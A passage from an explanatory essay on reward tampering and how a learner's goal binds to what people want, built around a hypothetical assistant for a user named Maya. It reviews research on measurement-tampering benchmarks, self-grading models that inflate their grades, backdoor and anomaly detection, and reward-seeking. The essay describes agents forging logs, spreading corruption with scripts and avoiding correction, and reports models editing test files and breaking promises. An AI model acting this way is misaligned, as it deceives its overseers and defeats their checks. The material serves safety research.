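Maya's assistant could learn about three kinds of evening: a warm room that suits her, a cold room with a forged log, and a cold room with an honest log. Suppose it receives verdicts on all three during each kind of evening, and its forging script changes every incoming verdict to "good".

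| Where the assistant is when the verdicts arrive | Verdict on the warm evening | Verdict on the forged evening | Verdict on the honest cold evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm evening | **good** | bad | bad |
| Forged evening | good | **good** | good |
| Honest cold evening | good | bad | **bad** |
| Majority | good | bad | bad |

Ordinary feedback provides only the three verdicts in bold. Even if the assistant knows that at most one kind of evening is corrupt, four possibilities remain: no verdict is wrong, or any one of the three is. With decoupled feedback, a majority vote in each column gives the right answer.

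The theorem generalises this example. The agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can receive a verdict either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the verdicts can be wrong, so most are correct. In the table, q is 1 and each kind of evening has verdicts from three states. The expected learning time is finite, but the proof's bound on it is loose. If the assistant can move between any two of the three evenings in one step, the bound on the expected time to collect the nine verdicts is 972 steps. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, its average regret shrinks to zero if it maximises expected true reward.

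This result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the verdict concerns. That assumption fits a forged log or a broken microphone, but not a mistake of Maya's. If she doesn't know that the heater leaks carbon monoxide, she will approve of the warm evening wherever the agent is when it receives her verdict, so a majority vote will also be wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem also extends to decoupled feedback, because without assumptions an agent cannot distinguish accurate verdicts from verdicts that are all wrong in a consistent way.

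The assistant must also be unable to spread the corruption. If it installs a script that keeps altering verdicts after the forged evening ends, most of the verdicts it receives will soon be corrupt. The guarantee of low regret also assumes that the agent already wants the true reward. Decoupled feedback gives such an agent the evidence it needs, but an agent that wants "good" entries in the log could learn all the true rewards and still prefer the forged evening.

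### Evaluating predicted states

The designers could also change what the assistant does with its feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to look for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper. An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility, so without such a path it has no reason to interfere.

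Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake until the agent visits the user, which corrects it. Stepping on certain tiles also changes how much the program rewards rocks or diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses these tiles to make both rewarding, then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

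One remedy is for the agent to evaluate future states with its current reward program, so that it gains nothing if a later program gives more reward. But if the agent expects its future self to follow whatever program it has then, it will avoid the user, because the user's correction would make it stop pursuing its current goal. If it plans as though it would always follow the current program, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles.

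*Direct learning* treats the user's preference as a latent variable and feedback as evidence about it. Under suitable assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is mostly desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. As with Maya's slips, the designers have to supply a theory of errors because the agent can't learn one from the data. They would have to specify how often her feedback is polite rather than truthful and how a forged entry differs from a real one. If they got this wrong, the assistant might ignore her when she was telling the truth.

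Another design, which needs no such theory, has the agent optimise the reward program that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. If Maya's assistant could predict what she would have said had it never pestered her, it would gain nothing by pestering her. But it would also ignore a real correction that she would not have made in the imagined case.

An agent may also feed the reward program false information without changing the program itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can effectively tape small pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. To prevent this, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent be rewarded for what its world model represents, not for its sensor readings. His approach works like Demski's model-utility learning.

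Suppose Maya's assistant is comparing two plans, and its world model correctly predicts the results of both.

| Plan | Predicted P | Predicted R | Predicted S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | yes | yes | yes |
| Type "good" into the log | no | no | yes |

If the assistant evaluates plans by what it expects to read in the log, both plans succeed and the second takes less time. If it evaluates the predicted state of the room, only the first succeeds. But the predicted state also includes the log, so an evaluation function that takes S as its input from the world model will still approve both plans. This method therefore stops the assistant from fooling its own sensors only if the function already takes P as its input, which is the binding the designers were trying to establish.

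Everitt and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in general terms. They argue that rewards based on the world model solve the problem only if the reward function interprets the model correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out model states that the function misinterprets. They add that training a model to predict observations favors representing progress on the task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress.

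If the designers could first establish the binding, this method would help preserve it. An assistant that later learned that labels follow the log would update its world model without changing its goal.

### Language models that grade themselves

Language models provide a simple test of what happens when a system controls its own record. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

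- In *Control*, the model answers and receives an external score as its reward.
- In *Honest*, it answers and then grades its own answer, but its reward is still the external score.
- In *Selfgrade*, it also grades its own answer, and that grade is its reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade affects the reward. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

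The theory predicts inflated grades. If a top grade always earns a reward of 1 and honest grading earns at most r on average, the top grade earns an average of at least 1 − r more per round. In Selfgrade, Llama's average reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control.

Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average self-assigned grade minus the average external score. In Selfgrade it was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. In Honest it was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic. Some models inflated their grades but still did the work. Mistral, for example, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in Selfgrade.

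Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries, but more than half of it remained. This is not very surprising, because the model's reward in the Honest condition depended only on its summary, not on the accuracy of its grades. If the model was already overconfident, training would probably have done little to correct that. To get honest grades, the developers would probably have to reward accurate grades as well, which requires an external score they trust. ROUGE is itself only an indirect measure of quality, since a good summary can share few words with the reference.

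The study shows that training can quickly teach a model to exploit a reward that it writes itself. It provides less evidence about Cohen's argument, because the models did not have to form a hypothesis about where their reward came from or find a way to reach it. The prompt included a request for a grade, and training reinforced high grades. The study also doesn't show that the models had adopted high grades as a goal. Showing that would require tests in new situations.

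Africa and Ting warn that decoupling may not be enough for more capable models. A model that has learned that people read its grades might inflate them to influence whether those people deploy it or what they train it on next, even though the grades have no effect on the reward.

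## Off-distribution examples, extra sensors and questions to people

The preference, the report and the record fit the labels equally well only while they agree on every labelled episode. A single episode can distinguish between them if they imply different labels for it and someone who knows the truth labels it.

In the staged episode, a designer plays a recording of Maya's "good" in a cold, empty room and labels it "bad" by hand. P and R are false here and S is true. If the label is certainly right, odds of 5:3:2 on P, R and S become 5:3:0. On another day Maya agrees to say "good" in a cold room, and the designer again writes "bad", which eliminates R. The two episodes together leave only P, which 1,000 clean episodes could not do.

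A more cautious learner might allow a 1% chance that each label is a slip. Every such episode then shifts the odds by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. The shorter description of a log entry might give the learner a 17-bit bias towards S, but it would still favour P after three episodes.

But these episodes are hard to obtain. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Someone needs a further measurement to know the truth, and a capable AI might fool that measurement too. People may also be unable to construct a convincing deception and still understand the situation well enough to label it. The designers can easily play a recording to a microphone, but they cannot stage a trick that only the assistant could think of.

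Staged episodes also fail to rule out patched versions of S, such as "the log shows 'good' and nobody is playing a recording". If P takes 100 bits more to describe than S and each such exception takes 10, P becomes the shorter concept at the eleventh exception. But, as with the button in Cohen's camera example, a single clause can cover every staged case, and "unless the designers staged this evening" might take only 15 bits. An assistant with that concept would pass every staged test and forge the log when nothing was staged.

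### Finding disagreements without labels

The designers may have plenty of unlabelled evenings from after the assistant gained access to the files. A learner can use these to identify the candidates before anyone chooses between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on the unlabelled data. People then label a few of these unlabelled cases to find the best classifier.

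The number of labels needed depends on how often the classifiers' performance differs. Let N be the number of classifiers, δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ the difference in error rate between the best and the second best. Then

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough. Suppose one classifier tracks P perfectly, another tracks S, and they disagree on 10% of evenings. With δ = 5%, the formula gives 877 labels for randomly chosen evenings. If the designers label only evenings on which the two disagree, Δ rises to 1 and nine labels are enough.

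Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that such methods can force too much disagreement. They define the *mix rate* as the share of new cases on which the concepts really differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* works best when the mix rate is about a half, because the method pushes its classifiers towards statistical independence. If forged entries are rare, classifiers pushed to disagree on half of all evenings will disagree on some where the concepts do not differ. ACE instead finds the cases on which its classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those, up to a minimum share that the user sets. Across six data sets, it did better than the earlier methods when that minimum was no higher than the real mix rate and fairly close to it.

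The classifiers can still learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as whether the blinds are open. The method also needs unlabelled evenings on which P and S differ, so the learner can find the distinction only after somebody has forged the log or something similar has happened.

### Adding sensors

Extra instruments can reveal such evenings. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes *measurement anomalies*, which change one reading but not the hidden variable, from *mechanistic anomalies*, which change the hidden variable itself and so can affect everything downstream. A forged entry changes only the log, whereas a cold room also affects the thermometer, what Maya says and whether she fetches a jumper.

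A second microphone helps separate S from R, but it records the same polite "good" as the first. To separate R from P, the designers need evidence that does not depend on what Maya says, such as the jumper or her turning the heating up by hand.

Suppose three instruments always detect a right room, and each wrongly indicates one on 10% of bad evenings, independently of the others. If the designers label an evening "good" only when all three indicate a right room, they mislabel one bad evening in 1,000, compared with 100 using one instrument. The log is one of the three, so "the log shows 'good'" conflicts with the label on 99 of those 1,000 evenings.

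"All three instruments agree" fits every label, though, while P fits all but one. The extra sensors have replaced the old record with a better one, but this new hypothesis has the same small advantage over P that S had when the log contained slips. The independence assumption also fails once the assistant can affect the instruments, because it can make all three wrong at the same time.

### A benchmark for tampering

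Roger and colleagues built the first benchmark for this situation. In *measurement tampering*, an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer. In the *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* set, some examples are *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. A detector has to distinguish these from *real positives* without seeing any true answers from the untrusted set.

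| Data set | Text | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a "robber" and a "protector" alter a list | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the list | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A passage and rules for rewriting it | Three features of the rewritten passage | 5,313 | 2% |
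| Function correctness | A short program and its specification | Results of test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In one vault example, the robber's code swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already replaced the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three checks come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, tampering included, then looked for signs of the truth in its internal activations. They usually did this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. Their most successful method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses examples in which the measurements contradict one another. In the vault and the stories, a contradiction usually means that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained the probe to separate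 these partial attempts from trusted examples, hoping it would also recognise attempts that succeeded completely.

The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault data. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5. The concept they learned from perfectly accurate labels on easy cases tended to rank fakes above real successes on hard ones. On the text data, probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but scored well below a probe trained on the true answers. On the programs, no method beat the simplest baseline.

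Neither of the last two data sets contains failed tampering that leaves clear evidence. A program that fails some of its tests is usually just wrong. So the method's success seems to depend on failed attempts, which become rarer as an AI gets better at tampering. If Maya's assistant has an 80% chance of fooling each of three instruments, it leaves a contradiction in 48% of attempts. If the chance is 99% for each instrument, it leaves a contradiction in only 3% of attempts.

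Roger and colleagues suggest another structural clue, which is the reason the measurements agree. In honest cases they agree because of the outcome, and in fake ones they agree because someone arranged it. A model that predicts the measurements might represent these two reasons differently even when every reading is the same. But the study's data came from templates and prompts, and no AI was trying to escape detection.

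### Later results

Daniels and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the data sets. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original study. They suspect that random initialisation and data order explain the difference, so comparing the two studies' scores is not very informative.

Their own method, ACE, came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault and did less well on the stories, though it still clearly beat the baselines. It used no measurements from the untrusted set, so it doesn't need botched attempts, but it did need information about which way the concepts disagree. In these data, tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so if two concepts disagree about a case, the one that classifies it as "bad" is tracking the truth. Maya's designers could use the same rule for forged entries, but it would fail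 when the microphone is unplugged in a room that suits her.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, a related technique, looks for outputs that a model produces through unusual internal computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues consider the technique unready for high-stakes use.

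*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a newer detector that makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the model's loss changes on a new input and on trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the same machinery probably handles both. The method does not classify activations, which an adversary can disguise. On image models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, it averaged 0.93 on a standard rating, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models it scored at least 0.98 on the ranking measure used for tampering, even when the model had been built to disguise its activations.

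These results on planted triggers are strong, but they may not carry over to tampering. The detector also flags ordinary inputs that are unlike the trusted ones. If Maya takes up painting and wants bright light for the first time, a correct verdict on her new room might look as anomalous as a forged entry. If the designers train the assistant against any detector, "all the instruments agree and the detector flags nothing" becomes another candidate for what the assistant's value concept refers to.

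### Asking about described cases

The designers could describe to Maya a hypothetical evening when the room is cold and empty and the log contains a forged "good", then ask whether that would be a good outcome. She would say no, which counts against S without anyone having to forge a log entry. This is a form of decoupled feedback, because an evening that is only described cannot interfere with her answer.

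Questions can also separate P from Maya's opinion of the room, which scripted reports and edited logs could not do. The designers could ask, "Suppose the heater were leaking a gas you couldn't smell, and you felt perfectly happy. Would the room be as you want it?" If she says no, they have an example in which she would believe her preference is met when it isn't, and they got it without putting her in danger.

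*Stable Pointers to Value II* proposes imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything. These cases go further by testing the fourth candidate, "whatever someone labelled good in this training set". Maya might consider a comfortable room in a world with no designers, no logs and no assistant. If she calls the room good, her answer contradicts the fourth candidate, because nobody in that world labelled it.

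This works only if the learner applies the concept inside the imagined world. In the actual world, the designers have just written Maya's answer in a file, and the described room now belongs to a set of cases labelled good. A learner that applies the concept from the actual world can therefore keep the fourth candidate. So the proposal needs a learner that already takes a description to be about the world it describes, which is close to the ability the designers were trying to teach.

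A learner can also choose which questions to ask. A standard method is to pick the question whose answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty the most. The comparison of three questions below assumes odds of 5:3:2 on P, R and S, and that Maya's answers follow one of them exactly.

| Described evening | P | R | S | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room is right, Maya says so and the log shows it | good | good | good | 0 bits |
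| The room is cold, Maya is out and the log contains a forged "good" | bad | bad | good | 0.72 bits |
| The room is cold and Maya says "good" to end the conversation | bad | good | good | 1 bit |

The last question is the best, since an answer of "bad" leaves only P. More questions like the first would teach the learner nothing.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) applied this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the laptop and distance from people. An earlier method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions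 about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The person then sees two movements that differ mainly in the neglected features, along with a note about what to look at, and says which is better.

In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the revised starting beliefs and the notes each significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two worked better together.

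The method assumes a list of candidate features and uses a language model to estimate which are irrelevant. For Maya's assistant, such a filter would probably remove "the log contains 'good'" before anyone asked her a question. That might be the right result, but it would come from the language model's prior rather than her answers. The method also treats each answer as a noisy sign of what the person wants, so it doesn't account for answers people give to be polite.

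Asking people questions has a deeper limit, because their answers are also reports. The hypothesis "Maya would call this evening good if someone described it to her" fits every answer she gives. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues about evaluators who err only outside training also applies, since she may judge every training question correctly and still misjudge a later one. An assistant that pursued her approval of descriptions could heat the room with the leaking heater and leave the gas out of the description.

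This candidate is still better than R or S. If the descriptions were complete and Maya understood them, an assistant that pursued it would leave the log alone and stop pestering her. But a capable assistant's plans may depend on facts that nobody knows how to describe to her. Roger and colleagues expect a similar problem with simply asking a language model whether the diamond is there. They think that in hard cases the model would probably answer with what people would believe, because its training text contains no answers that required more than human understanding.

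### Training across levels of oversight

Another approach is to train on flawed feedback and describe its flaws to the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this in two small experiments. Each compares a model trained with accurate descriptions of its evaluator to one trained with shuffled descriptions and one trained with none.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned from 3,150 pairs of political prompts with answers written from four partisan viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. A label in each prompt described the viewpoint. At test time, the label instead described an unbiased evaluator, which did not appear in training. On 1,350 new pairs, the model treated both sides evenly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels.

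Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same request for balance. Partisan training therefore lowered the score considerably, and accurate labels prevented just under half of that drop. The result also depends on an automated grader from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, which had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label expressed it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. At test time the label was 0%.

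| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Accurate labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for accurate labels hides a split, since six of the nine training runs learned to follow the labels and three stayed sycophantic.

The scoring rule makes this a weaker test of extrapolation than it may appear. In half of the training examples *s* was below 1, so correcting the user already scored higher than agreeing. Across all levels, agreeing with a wrong answer scored an average of 1 point, the same as correcting it, so without labels the average score did not favor a change in the model's behavior. The labels let the model separate good feedback from bad. To behave well at 0%, it only had to continue the behavior that had already scored higher between 33% and 67%.

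Even if labels for Maya's frankness and the microphone's quality removed the errors caused by politeness and bad recording, they would not help with the gas, because neither label measures how well informed she is. The designers have to know which kinds of error exist before they can label them.

They also have to assume that the assistant takes the description of an ideal evaluator literally. It might instead treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator is judging, and no real evaluator is ideal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges this uncertainty but argues that models will probably give such labels some weight, and that people can describe how they give feedback more accurately than they can give perfect feedback. The second claim seems right for known flaws like Maya's politeness.

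### Acting before the tie is broken

An assistant may have to act while several candidates remain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit all the feedback the *feasible set*, F. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of F and act as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

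minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all rewards r in F

For an agent choosing a plan, L(r, x) is the difference between the best achievable result under r and the result of x. The *uninformativeness* of the feedback is the worst-case loss that remains. If it is too high, no plan is safe under every candidate, and the designers must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose heating Maya's room is worth 0.9 under every candidate, because the room takes half an hour to warm up. Pestering her into saying "good" is worth 1 under R and S, and forging the log is worth 1 only under S.

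| Action | Loss if P is the goal | Loss if R is the goal | Loss if S is the goal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pester Maya | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Forge the log | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Heating the room is the robust choice among these. It does slightly worse under R and S but avoids a disaster under P, and the assistant can choose it without knowing which candidate is right.

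If the assistant may choose at random, the rule strangely leads it to pester Maya on one evening in ten and heat the room on the other nine, because this lowers the worst-case loss from 0.1 to 0.09. The rule tries to limit the loss under every candidate, including the wrong ones. An assistant that maximised its lowest *value* across the candidates would heat the room every evening, so the choice of robust rule affects Maya.

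Sometimes no action suits every candidate. If Maya prefers dim light but always praises bright rooms in front of her mother, dim lamps score best under P, while bright ones score best under R and S. Either choice risks a loss of 1, and tossing a coin only reduces the expected loss to 0.5. Asking her privately beforehand would be better.

Robustness also becomes more restrictive as the feasible set grows. Lazzati and Metelli assume no probabilities over its members, so a far-fetched candidate counts as much as a likely one. If the set still includes the candidate in which Maya wants cold, badly lit rooms and nearly always misreports her wishes, heating the room no longer looks safe. Someone has to exclude that candidate on other grounds, and if they exclude P by mistake, the guarantee no longer covers what Maya wants.

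## Testing which cause a trained model tracks

Once Maya's assistant exists, its designers can test what it values. Watching it on ordinary evenings won't tell them much, but they could see how it responds to new information. Suppose the assistant came to believe that the speech software now logs "good" only for bright rooms, while Maya still likes dim ones. An assistant that values the room would leave the lamps alone, and one that values the log would turn them up.

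### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI use this idea to measure how language models respond to beliefs about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. Unlike the earlier self-grading experiment, which changed the reward itself, this one changes only the model's beliefs about the reward.

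Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, training each model to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that treat a false claim as fact, until the model acted as though the claim were true. The documents describe what graders or people prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so they give the model no such behaviour to imitate.

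Changing one belief at a time did not work, because the model could infer other beliefs from the changed one. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Similarly, an assistant that cared only about Maya's comfort might be told that the software rewards bright rooms, infer that she likes them, and turn up the lamps for her sake.

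Their solution was to put two preferences in conflict. One copy of the model reads about 9,200 documents in which the grader wants some feature f and another authority wants the opposite. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. If Rate is how often a copy's work shows f, the measurement is

Rate(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − Rate(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

A positive result means the model follows the grader over another authority. That authority is the worldwide community of people who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. Most of the features are coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks.

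To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, reversing the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of one feature by 81 percentage points in the version trained to please the grader.

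On three other sets of tasks, it again identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. That training did move the model towards users, so the explanation is plausible. Still, the one failure concerned the target closest to what Maya's designers want, so they should rely less on the absolute size of a gap and more on how it changes.

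### What the models did

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. This run focused on capabilities and omitted safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on, whichever authority opposed it. This increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

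In a further test, about honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the preferences are reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

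Reversing the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The large change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word even though the leadership in them wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

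The good behaviour here depended on a belief about the grader, even though a promise-breaking rate of 9% would look excellent in an ordinary safety test. OpenAI has made a similar point about models that reason about monitoring. If they behave well mainly because they believe someone is watching, they will behave well in deployment only where they believe that.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with flawed scoring. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. The average shift for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so training on one kind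 of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

The researchers describe several limits:

- The documents about one authority may be more convincing than those about another. This could bias a single measurement, though it would not explain changes between checkpoints.
- Models do not always recall the implanted beliefs during complex tasks, so a small gap could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor implant.
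- The finetuning may change a model in other ways, and more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.
- The versions trained to please a known authority may have learned only surface patterns, which are easier to detect than a deep preference.
- Most tasks were short, and the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run.
- An authority that the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does.

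### What this shows about binding

The grader belongs near the downstream end of the causal chain, with Maya's report and the log. The study is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on something downstream, in a real training run as well as in a toy example.

The study compares the grader with people but doesn't separate people's preferences from their reports, so it doesn't show that a model siding with users would be tracking what they want. The models learned about users' preferences from documents, such as style guides citing research on what developers favour. A model that tracks what users want would respond to these documents in the same way as one that tracks what users are believed to say they want.

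The same method could be used for that comparison if the documents described the two as different. Maya's designers might try these contrasts and have a second copy of the assistant read the reverse of each.

| What the invented documents describe | Lamps if the goal is P | Lamps if the goal is R | Lamps if the goal is S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya wants dim lamps but always praises bright ones, and the log is accurate | dim | bright | bright |
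| Maya wants dim lamps and praises them, but the software logs "good" only for bright ones | dim | dim | bright |

The assistant would need separate concepts of what Maya wants and what she says she wants, and the documents would have to change the right one. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has good reason to represent its user, its developer and its grader. The distinction between a person's wishes and her words is finer, so an implanted belief could more easily attach to the wrong concept.

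Their definition also leaves open why a model follows the grader. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. An assistant that valued P could in principle follow the log for the second reason. The measurement shows what the behaviour depends on, which narrows down the possible final goals but doesn't identify which one the model has.

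### What behaviour can bound

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) is relevant to how much the designers could learn by observation alone, without altering the assistant's beliefs. It derives limits for an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under its internal causal model. An observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model. The agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Someone then changes that environment, and the observer tries to rule out at least one decision the agent might make there.

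In their example, a medical AI predicts exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Doctors then consider using it for people whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might predict that the second treatment will do anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first. Two internal models can give the same predictions for every ordinary patient and still lead to different treatment choices for the new ones, so the observer cannot rule out either model.

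When each decision either succeeds or fails and the agent has no further information about the situation, their general condition becomes simple. After someone sets a variable Z to the value z, the observer can rule out decision b in favour of a exactly when

Pr(z and success, if the agent chooses a) + Pr(z and failure, if it chooses b) > 1

Both probabilities come from the original environment. Suppose the log was open to editing on a share q of Maya's training evenings, and on those evenings heating the room succeeded 90% of the time and trying to forge an entry failed 90% of the time. If the designers leave the log open permanently, they can rule out forgery only if 0.9q + 0.9q is more than 1, so the log must have been open on more than about 56% of training evenings. If it was open less often, the assistant might believe that those evenings were unusual in some hidden way and were poor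 evidence about the new arrangement.

Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the limits. However, if the agent knows that something about the log will change but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

All of this assumes that the observer can see the agent's real utility, which Maya's designers can't do. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a hidden substitute for the intended goal. Unless we assume something about how the two goals are related, the agent's behaviour in training doesn't limit what it might prefer elsewhere. In the medical example, they assume that whenever the intended measure indicates health, the substitute does too at least 90% of the time. Their bounds then allow the second treatment to look up to 0.64 worse than the first, and the first up to 0.82 worse than the second.

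The calculation about the open log applies to P only if the designers assume that the assistant's goal agrees with P even when the assistant tries to forge an entry. P and S differ in those cases, so the designers would already be assuming most of the answer.

### Probes trained where two sources agree

Researchers can also look inside the network for a representation of the upstream cause. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". For example, when the prompt mentioned Bob, a model would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the models' activations, using only the Alice prompts.

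On those prompts the model's answer is also the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the truth or what the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues point out this ambiguity. The Bob prompts separate these two possibilities. The best probing method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than any in the probe's training set.

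Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Two methods that make little use of labels rarely followed the output, but they were less accurate to begin with. The choice of layer or method can therefore determine which cause the probe tracks, and testing on the Alice prompts alone would not reveal this.

A network trained to give wrong answers can still contain the right ones in a form that a simple probe can find, which is encouraging. But the models gave Bob's wrong answers, so finding P inside Maya's assistant would not show that the assistant acts on it.

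The experiment also doesn't rule out a candidate that resembles R, "what a well-informed person would say". People already knew the right answers to all the questions, so this candidate fits the successful probes as well as "what is true" does. To separate the two, experimenters would need questions that well-informed people get wrong but whose answers the experimenters know.

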